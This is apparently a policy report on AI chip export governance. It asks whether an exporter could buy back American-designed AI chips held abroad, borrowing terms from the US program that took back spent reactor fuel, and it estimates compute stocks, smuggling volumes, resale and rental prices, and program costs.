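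One way to estimate the world's total AI computing capacity in mid-2026 is to extrapolate from the largest data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centers had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents (12 million / 0.27). This estimate may be too high, because the data centers include some still under construction.

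The other estimate of the world total starts with China, which had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures on smuggling. China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, which suggests a world total of about 20 million then. Capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth at that rate brings the total to about 32 million by mid-2026.

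The table applies the national shares given by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, to both totals.

| Location | Share of capacity received since 2022 | Estimated stock in mid-2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 72% | 23–32 |
| China | about 10% | 3–4 |
| Elsewhere | about 18% | 6–8 |
| World | 100% | 32–44 |

The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese chips probably account for no more than about 3 percent of the world total. Without them, the stock of American-designed chips abroad is roughly 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents.

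At the H100's original price, that stock would be worth about $270 billion to $370 billion. Newer chips provide more computation per dollar, so the owners paid less. Even at half that price, buying everything back would cost well over $100 billion.

The stock of AI chips abroad is growing quickly, although more slowly than the stock in the United States. The computing capacity that chip designers add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The United States took 78 percent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The remaining 22 percent still adds a great deal to the stock abroad because total output has grown so much.

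Growth in computing capacity also limits what a single round of returns could achieve. If the world's total capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, the chips in use today will make up 38 percent of the total in one year and 15 percent in two. If a government took back old chips while its companies kept exporting new ones, the buyers would soon regain their lost capacity.

### How long do the chips stay useful?

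AI chips generally last several years, though analysts disagree about how long. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

AI chips stop being used for the most demanding work sooner. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. By that measure, the H100 was nearing the end of its use in frontier training in 2026. Its owners can still use it to run finished models or train smaller ones.

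The amount of computation a dollar buys has roughly doubled every 2.5 years. If that continues, a buyer in 2027 could get an H100's worth of computation for about $8,500, a quarter of the H100's 2022 price. New chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes old ones even less attractive. An exporter that waited could therefore expect to pay less to take a chip back, but by then the owner would have got most of the use out of it.

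Shortages can keep prices above the level calculated here. Leaders at most major AI companies have said they want to buy more chips than they can get, and an owner who cannot find a replacement has a strong reason to keep an old chip.

### How well are their locations known?

A government that wants to recover chips first has to find them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public map, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could probably locate some of the rest by asking large cloud companies, which know where their own equipment is. Smuggled chips and small installations are much harder to trace.

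Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites another estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates use different units and periods, so they do not necessarily conflict.

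Investigators can document only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, and C4ADS believes the true volume was larger. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show who has the chips now.

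One large group of chips may be easier to find. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. The Chinese government had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so this stock was nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

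The owners of these H200s would probably sell more readily than a company already running its chips in a data center, since stored chips earn nothing and lose value. But if they expected China to approve the imports soon, they would want close to what Chinese buyers would pay. The Chinese government could also block a purchase if it wanted the chips to stay, or make one pointless by approving the imports.

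### What have people proposed?

American proposals, such as *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), have concentrated on preventing smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require companies to verify the location of their AI chips. The bill leaves the method open, and periodic inspections could cover data centers that are not connected to the internet.

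CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, favors a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

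300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip.

CSET concluded that such a system would be affordable and produce useful leads, but that its weaknesses had received too little attention. It recommended inspections to follow up the leads, and a single body responsible for knowing where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales. An exporter would need much the same information to contact owners about returning their chips.

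Proposals for international agreements go further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would list their chips and where they are, and update the entry after every sale. It also discusses modifying existing chips so that they could run AI models but not train them. If this worked, owners could keep their chips and much of the chips' value, but lose the ability to train models, which is the use that would most worry other governments. Changing the chips' software and security in this way would require further research.

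*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers to a registry. Members would later add random audits and built-in chip controls. They would promise not to use the chips for excessively risky training, and countries outside the agreement would have restricted access to the most advanced chips.

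The proposal closest to a take-back program is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Within 120 days after it takes effect, each government would have to find and list all the chip clusters the treaty covers and move them into facilities it had declared to a monitoring body. Inspectors would have access to these facilities, and the monitoring body could ask a government to concentrate its chips in fewer places. Governments would have to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips and could not destroy them without oversight.

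The treaty would gather existing chips, including those whose owners still want them, but would not require their return to the country that exported them. This makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, since no country has to hand its chips to a rival, but a government that left could take back control of the chips on its territory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that it seems difficult to protect an agreement against a member that later decides to break it. Returning the chips to the exporter would reduce that risk in the countries that gave them up, but would leave the exporter with more computing power than before.

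Manufacturers already take back some equipment for commercial reasons. Chip and server makers replace faulty products under warranty and often want the old ones returned. Large server makers such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also collect or buy used equipment from business customers. A government could use these channels to inspect, pack and ship chips. But the channels exist to repair, resell or recycle hardware, and reselling a recovered chip abroad would defeat the purpose of a security program.

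None of these proposals is known to cite the Acceptance Program as a model, so the comparison between returning reactor fuel and returning AI chips is this report's own.

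## Which terms of the fuel program could be used for AI chips?

An exporter of AI chips could adopt most of the fuel program's terms with some changes, but it would have to pay owners to return their chips. Reactor operators paid DOE to take their spent fuel, or at least gave it up free, because they had no further use for it, whereas a working AI chip earns its owner money.

### Price

DOE charged only operators in high-income countries, so those operators and American taxpayers shared the cost of handling the nuclear waste. Returning a working chip creates no such cost. Owners in rich and poor countries can rent out a chip or sell it on an international market, so they lose about the same amount by giving one up. The exporter therefore has little reason to vary what it pays for a returned chip according to the income of the owner's country.

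Export controls affect a chip's price much more than the income of the owner's country does. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June 2026 that servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020, had tripled in price in China and cost up to $82,000. The premium is even larger for newer chips. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found sellers asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price.

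The condition for returning spent fuel, worked out earlier, also applies to chips. An owner returns an item if p ≥ U − D + s, where p is the payment, U is the value of further use, D is the cost of disposing of the item another way, and s is the cost of sending it back. For a working chip, unlike spent fuel, U is positive and D is usually negative, because used chips can be sold. In July 2026 an American company opened a marketplace for used A100s and H100s, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for up to tens of thousands of chips.

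If return is free but unpaid, an owner gives an item up only when the disposal cost it avoids (D) is at least as large as the value of continued use (U). That was not true of reactor fuel with years of use left. GAO found in July 2004 that 35 of the 66 research reactors still using HEU in DOE's conversion program could have switched to LEU, but most of the 35 had no plans to. Some of their operators kept their HEU even though they could have returned it free. Working chips are also valuable to keep, and they would be even harder to recover without payment, because their owners don't face a disposal bill like the one the operator of a small reactor would eventually have faced.

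Chips lose their usefulness sooner than reactor fuel. A small reactor could run on the same HEU for another 20 years, whereas Microsoft retired its cloud service based on Nvidia's V100 chips after about seven and a half years, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). So a chip owner who refuses a modest payment today may accept it in a few years.

### What would 10,000 older chips cost?

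Suppose a foreign cloud company owns 10,000 A100s and rents them out. To get them back, the exporter has to offer at least what the company could get by selling the chips to somebody else or by continuing to rent them out, whichever is more.

Resale prices vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that in October 2026 a dealer listed 9,600 retired A100s for $59.7 million, with 4,200 processors and 300 racks included in the price. That is about $6,200 per A100, or $62 million for 10,000. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, gives an asking price of $7,800 for one refurbished A100 with the smaller memory. Barkr put the price at $10,000 to $15,000 in April, which would make 10,000 chips worth $100 million to $150 million. But Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as security, so it has an interest in a strong resale market.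 Anyone selling 10,000 chips at once would also probably have to accept less per chip. The eBay listing is the closest match in size, but it gives only an asking price.

Rents are easier to establish. The cloud company Massed Compute listed an A100 at $1.35 an hour on 8 October, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Its price for an H100 was $2.73, and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers actually paid $2.74 that month. The A100 price is therefore probably close to the market rate as well.

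Assume that customers rent each chip for 7,000 hours a year, about 80 percent of the time, and that electricity, space, staff and repairs cost the company 85 cents per rented hour. Each chip then earns 50 cents an hour, or $3,500 a year, and the whole fleet earns $35 million. Assume also that the company can keep this up for three years and then sell the chips for $1,000 each. With a discount rate of 15 percent, which is high because the income is uncertain, the fleet is worth

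35/1.15 + 35/1.15² + (35 + 10)/1.15³ ≈ $86 million.

If the exporter collects the chips at its own expense, s is close to zero, and the company should accept $86 million, or $8,600 per chip. If the company could sell the whole fleet at Barkr's prices, the exporter would have to pay at least $100 million.

The running cost is the weakest of these assumptions. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a commentary from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that an A100 rent of $1.35 an hour covered little more than the cost of operating the chip. If the company cleared only 15 cents per chip per hour, the fleet would earn $10.5 million a year, and the company would do better to sell it at the eBay price, if it could find a buyer.

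Later evidence suggests that old chips earn more than that. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Electricity for data centers is scarce, so CoreWeave would be unlikely to commit it to A100s for that long if they made almost no money.

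The table shows the lowest payment the owner should accept now and in three years. The second row is for a case in which the chip shortage lasts and the A100s earn the same income for five years and are then worthless.

| Assumption | Payment needed now | Payment needed in three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| $35 million a year for three years, then $1,000 per chip | $86 million | $10 million |
| $35 million a year for five years, then nothing | $117 million | $57 million |
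| $10.5 million a year for three years, then $1,000 per chip, with a buyer at $62 million today | $62 million | $10 million |

The exporter would get little computing capacity for this money. An A100 can do a little under a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the fleet is equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100s, less than 0.05% of the estimated stock of American-designed chips abroad.

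### Replacement chips with location checks

Mexico gave up its HEU in exchange for LEU fuel worth at least as much. An exporter could similarly offer the cloud company access to new chips that regularly prove where they are if the company hands over the old ones.

Such an offer is worth most to an owner who cannot otherwise buy new chips, because of a shortage or the need for an export license. Suppose the exporter lets the company buy new chips with the same total capacity as the old fleet. They would cost $88 million at $27,500 per H100-equivalent, the middle of Barkr's range for a used H100. New chips use less electricity for the same work, so assume they earn $50 million a year for five years, which is worth $168 million at the same discount rate. The company would gain $80 million from the purchase and lose $86 million by giving up its old fleet, so the exporter would need to add only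 about $6 million in cash, instead of paying $86 million.

The exporter can use replacements as payment only if it or its government controls access to new chips. If the company can already buy as many as it wants, permission to buy them is worth nothing to it, and the exporter has to pay the full price for the chips it takes back. American officials already control sales that need a license.

The location checks would be a small burden for an honest cloud company, but an owner who hoped to resell the new chips in China at several times the American price would probably refuse the offer. A refusal could help inspectors decide where to look first, though it would not prove bad intentions, since a company might object to an American server checking on its equipment.

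The fuel exchange made the material itself safer, but a new chip with a location check can still train any model the old chip could, and faster. A chip exchange would help against smuggling but would not slow AI development in the country where the chips are. If smuggling is the only concern and the old chips also support location checks, the exporter could leave them in place and pay the owner to enroll them.

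### Eligibility by origin

The fuel program accepted only uranium enriched in the United States, which limited the American commitment to material the country had supplied.

An equivalent rule for AI chips could cover any that were subject to American export law when they were first sold. It could not depend on where the chips were made, because most American-designed chips are made in Taiwan. Covering only these chips would still limit the exporter's commitment. It would leave out little computing capacity for now, because Chinese-designed chips are a small share of the world total, but it would leave out more if that share grew.

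The exporter would also have to decide whether to accept smuggled chips, and on what terms. The United States had approved its exports of reactor fuel, so DOE did not face this problem on any significant scale. Refusing smuggled chips would leave the most worrying ones in use, while paying the market price for them would reward the smugglers. A reasonable compromise would be to accept them without payment and promise not to prosecute the person who hands them over.

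### A change in what the owner does next

DOE required operators who could convert their reactors to low-enriched uranium to agree to do so, because otherwise they could have emptied their storage pools and kept buying HEU. That reason applies even more strongly to chips, because an owner can replace them much faster than an operator can refuel a reactor.

A chip owner could promise not to buy unmonitored chips for several years, or to report all new purchases. Either promise would be harder to check than conversion was. Inspectors can see what fuel is in a reactor, and going back to HEU would require a new supply of it, but a cloud company could buy chips through a subsidiary or rent them from someone else. The exporter could pay in yearly installments and stop if it discovered a breach, giving the owner a continuing reason to comply.

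DOE took no fuel from operators who refused to convert their reactors, but a chip exporter could still take back chips from owners who refuse to make the promise and pay them less. The exporter would not need the promise from a company that is closing down, just as DOE did not require conversion of reactors that were scheduled to close.

### The most dangerous items first

An operator with both HEU and LEU spent fuel had to send the HEU first. DOE was less systematic in deciding which countries and sites should come first. A later GAO audit found that DOE had not finished ranking the nuclear materials held abroad to identify the most vulnerable.

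Chip owners would offer their oldest chips first, because those earn the least. At the end of November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An exporter that offered the same price for every chip would receive mostly old ones, such as A100s. It could require owners to hand over their newest chips before it accepted older ones, but it would then have to pay several times as much per chip.

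The most dangerous chips are also harder to identify than the most dangerous fuel. Enrichment is a good guide to whether uranium is weapons material, wherever it is, but the danger from an H100 depends on who uses it and how many other chips it is connected to. Ten thousand H100s in one data center can train a large model, and they would be much less useful for training one if they were spread among ten thousand university laboratories. The exporter would do better to rank chips by cluster size, user and risk of diversion than by model number.

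### A closing date

According to the Arms Control Association, DOE set an end date for the program so that the United States would not become everyone's "garbage can". This reason does not apply to chips, because their owners can dispose of them without the exporter's help.

A better reason for a chip take-back to close early is that a fixed offer rewards waiting. Suppose the exporter offers the cloud company a fixed $86 million and keeps the offer open for three years. The company would do best to keep renting out the chips, earning $35 million a year, and then collect $86 million for a fleet that would otherwise be worth $10 million. DOE's unchanged fee gave reactor operators a similar reason to delay, but the gain from waiting is far larger for chips.

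The exporter could close the offer after a few months, or reduce the price as the chips age. To remove the owners' advantage from waiting, on the assumptions in the first row of the table, it would have to cut its offer to $64 million after one year, $39 million after two and $10 million after three. Owners would also have to believe that the exporter would not extend the offer or raise the price later. DOE's extensions show how hard it is for a government to convince them of that.

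A second date would determine which chips qualify. DOE excluded reactors that started up after the program began, and an exporter could similarly exclude chips that left the factory after it announced the offer.

### When the exporter becomes the owner

DOE's rules on when it took title to the fuel were mainly about who would be liable for a nuclear accident at sea. Chips are no more dangerous to transport than other electronics, so ordinary insurance should be enough.

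Transferring title would raise a different problem for chips, because many owners have borrowed against them. CoreWeave used its H100s as collateral for a $2.3 billion loan in 2023, according to Barkr. In China, a borrower used a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to filings described by EconoTimes. Any lender with a claim on the chips would have to release that claim before the exporter could take them. Part of the payment would then go to the lender, and an owner who owed more than the exporter offered might be unable to sell.

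The exporter could also take title to the chips before moving them, as DOE eventually did with some fuel. It could buy the chips in place and lease them back to the company for a year or two. The company would keep its customers while it looked for replacements, and the exporter would have a contract that required the chips' return. This would cost less at first than removing working chips, but the exporter would own equipment in a country whose courts and police it did not control.

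### Somewhere to put the chips

Unlike reactor fuel, chips don't need a permanent repository or a state willing to host radioactive material. The 9,600 A100s on eBay would fit in 300 racks in an ordinary warehouse, and a recycling company could shred them.

Destroying working chips would waste most of what the exporter paid for them. If it resold the 10,000 A100s at home for the eBay price of $62 million, the net cost in the example would fall from $86 million to $24 million, plus transport. The difference might be larger in practice, because Barkr finds that chips installed in a data center with secure power are worth more than the same chips in storage.

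Reselling the chips at home would make the program cheaper but harder to defend abroad. Foreign governments could fairly say that the exporter was moving computing capacity to itself under the name of security. If the aim is to limit AI development everywhere, including in the exporting country, the exporter would have to destroy the chips or place them under international inspection.

### Could the owners simply buy new chips?

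Reactor operators received no money for the spent fuel they returned, so returning it could not fund purchases of more HEU. The cloud company would have $86 million to spend. It could buy about 3,100 used H100s at $27,500 each, which would replace nearly all the capacity it had given up. Past trends suggest a price of about $8,500 per H100-equivalent in 2027, and at that price the money would buy roughly three times the old capacity. A cash payment with no conditions could therefore leave the owner with more computing power than before where new chips are freely available.

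The objection is weaker where export controls keep new chips out. Assuming eight chips per server, which is typical, 10,000 A100s in China would cost about $103 million at $82,000 per server. With that money, the owner could buy only 30 B300 servers at the highest price Ferreira reports. Those servers would have the capacity of roughly 540 H100s, about a sixth of the capacity the owner had given up. The loss would probably be smaller, because the owner might find better value in smuggled H200s or Chinese chips. But the Chinese government also has an interest in keeping the A100s and could stop them from leaving the country.

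A take-back therefore makes the most sense if new supply is effectively limited, or if owners receive chips the exporter can monitor in exchange for their old ones. In an open market, it would mostly help owners upgrade to newer chips.

### Would payment reward hoarding?

Anyone who expects the exporter to buy chips has a reason to stockpile them. Paying Chinese prices would be especially unwise, because traders could buy B300 servers elsewhere, smuggle them into China and sell them to the exporter at a profit. Owners who had planned to sell might also hold out for a better offer.

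The exporter could reduce this risk by buying only chips sold before the announcement, asking for proof of purchase and paying one price worldwide, no higher than the price in open markets. It would then recover few chips from China, where owners could get more from local buyers. That is a drawback, but a program that paid five times the American price would soon create more smuggling than it removed.

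Holding chips idle is also expensive. In the example, a company that took its A100s out of service to wait for a higher offer would lose $3,500 per chip each year. Stockpiling is a greater risk with chips that their owners cannot use, such as the H200s held in Hong Kong pending China's permission to import them.

### Why not wait until the chips are cheap?

If the owner's price will fall from $86 million to $10 million in three years, the exporter could save $76 million by waiting to buy the chips back. But the owner would use the chips during those three years, which is what the exporter wanted to prevent. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, today's chips will also make up only about 6 percent of the total by then, so the exporter would gain little from the purchase.

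Prices haven't fallen as many people expected, either. Princeton CITP, which thought newer chips would make the H100 uneconomical to run, recorded a rent of $2.10 an hour in December 2025. By late November 2026, the rent was about 40 percent higher. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that companies kept their rented chips even after prices rose in early 2026. One reason demand has lasted, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, is that older chips can run openly available AI models cheaply. An exporter that had waited since 2025 for H100s to become cheap would have had to compete with this demand.

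The rise in rents may not last. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100's rent rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in September. It was lower again by November. According to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), in the newspaper 星島日報, some analysts think the increase over the past year partly reflects tight credit. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* finds that the H100 has kept nearly 80 percent of its original value, but relays a warning that the industry's profit margins are thin. If demand collapsed, heavily indebted owners might sell recent chips at a large discount. An exporter that wanted to buy them would need to have money and legal authority ready, since private buyers would want them too.

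### Owners who mean harm

An owner who wants chips for a weapons program will not sell them back. Iran and Pakistan refused to return HEU they no longer needed, even at no charge, and there is no reason to expect more cooperation over chips that still work.

This is a good argument against relying on a take-back to deal with hostile governments or committed smugglers. Buying from other owners could still be useful, because chips can be resold. James reports that when smuggling into China became harder in 2026, buyers there bid up the price of five-year-old A100s. Used chips in friendly countries could therefore supply people whom the exporter would never have licensed, and smugglers cannot buy the ones that the exporter has already bought.

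Buying back chips would have a modest effect while the used market is large and smugglers can offer more than the exporter. The exporter has to compare the cost of buying chips from honest owners with the cost of inspecting the chips or tracking resales. Inspection will usually be cheaper for chips in a known company's well-run data center.

### Where a take-back could still work

The most promising cases are those in which the owner has already stopped using the chips, or never had a right to keep them.

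Retired chips are the closest equivalent to spent fuel. A company that needs its limited electricity for newer chips will remove the old ones anyway, so the exporter only has to match their resale price. That price may be close to zero for the oldest models, so free collection and secure erasure of stored data might be enough. The exporter would mostly recover weak chips this way, much as DOE recovered a good deal of LEU, but it would keep them out of the used market. It would have to act quickly because dealers also want equipment they can resell.

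A supplier that leases chips would not need to pay customers to return them, because the lease already requires their return, as American leases of reactor fuel did before 1964. Chips are already leased on a large scale, and Barkr describes companies set up to buy chips and lease them to AI developers. A government could encourage exporters to lease their most powerful chips to foreign customers. Some customers would still refuse to return them, but the supplier could withhold technical support and future deliveries, and it would have a legal claim that a seller does not have.

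Damaged chips are worth little to the owner until someone repairs or replaces them. A manufacturer can require the owner to return a faulty chip before it sends a new one, and match the serial number against its records. This would stop chips reported as broken from being repaired and resold, though it would not reduce the owner's computing capacity. It would also give the manufacturer a regular check on whether a customer still had the chips it bought.

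Chips that nobody has installed yet are the most valuable to buy back. Some come from canceled orders, which Barkr says brought some of Nvidia's newest chips onto the resale market in early 2026. Uninstalled chips earn nothing in storage, and an owner without a data center ready for them may welcome a buyer. Stopping a doubtful shipment before it leaves costs even less. In November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, EconoTimes reported, as the American government tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips.
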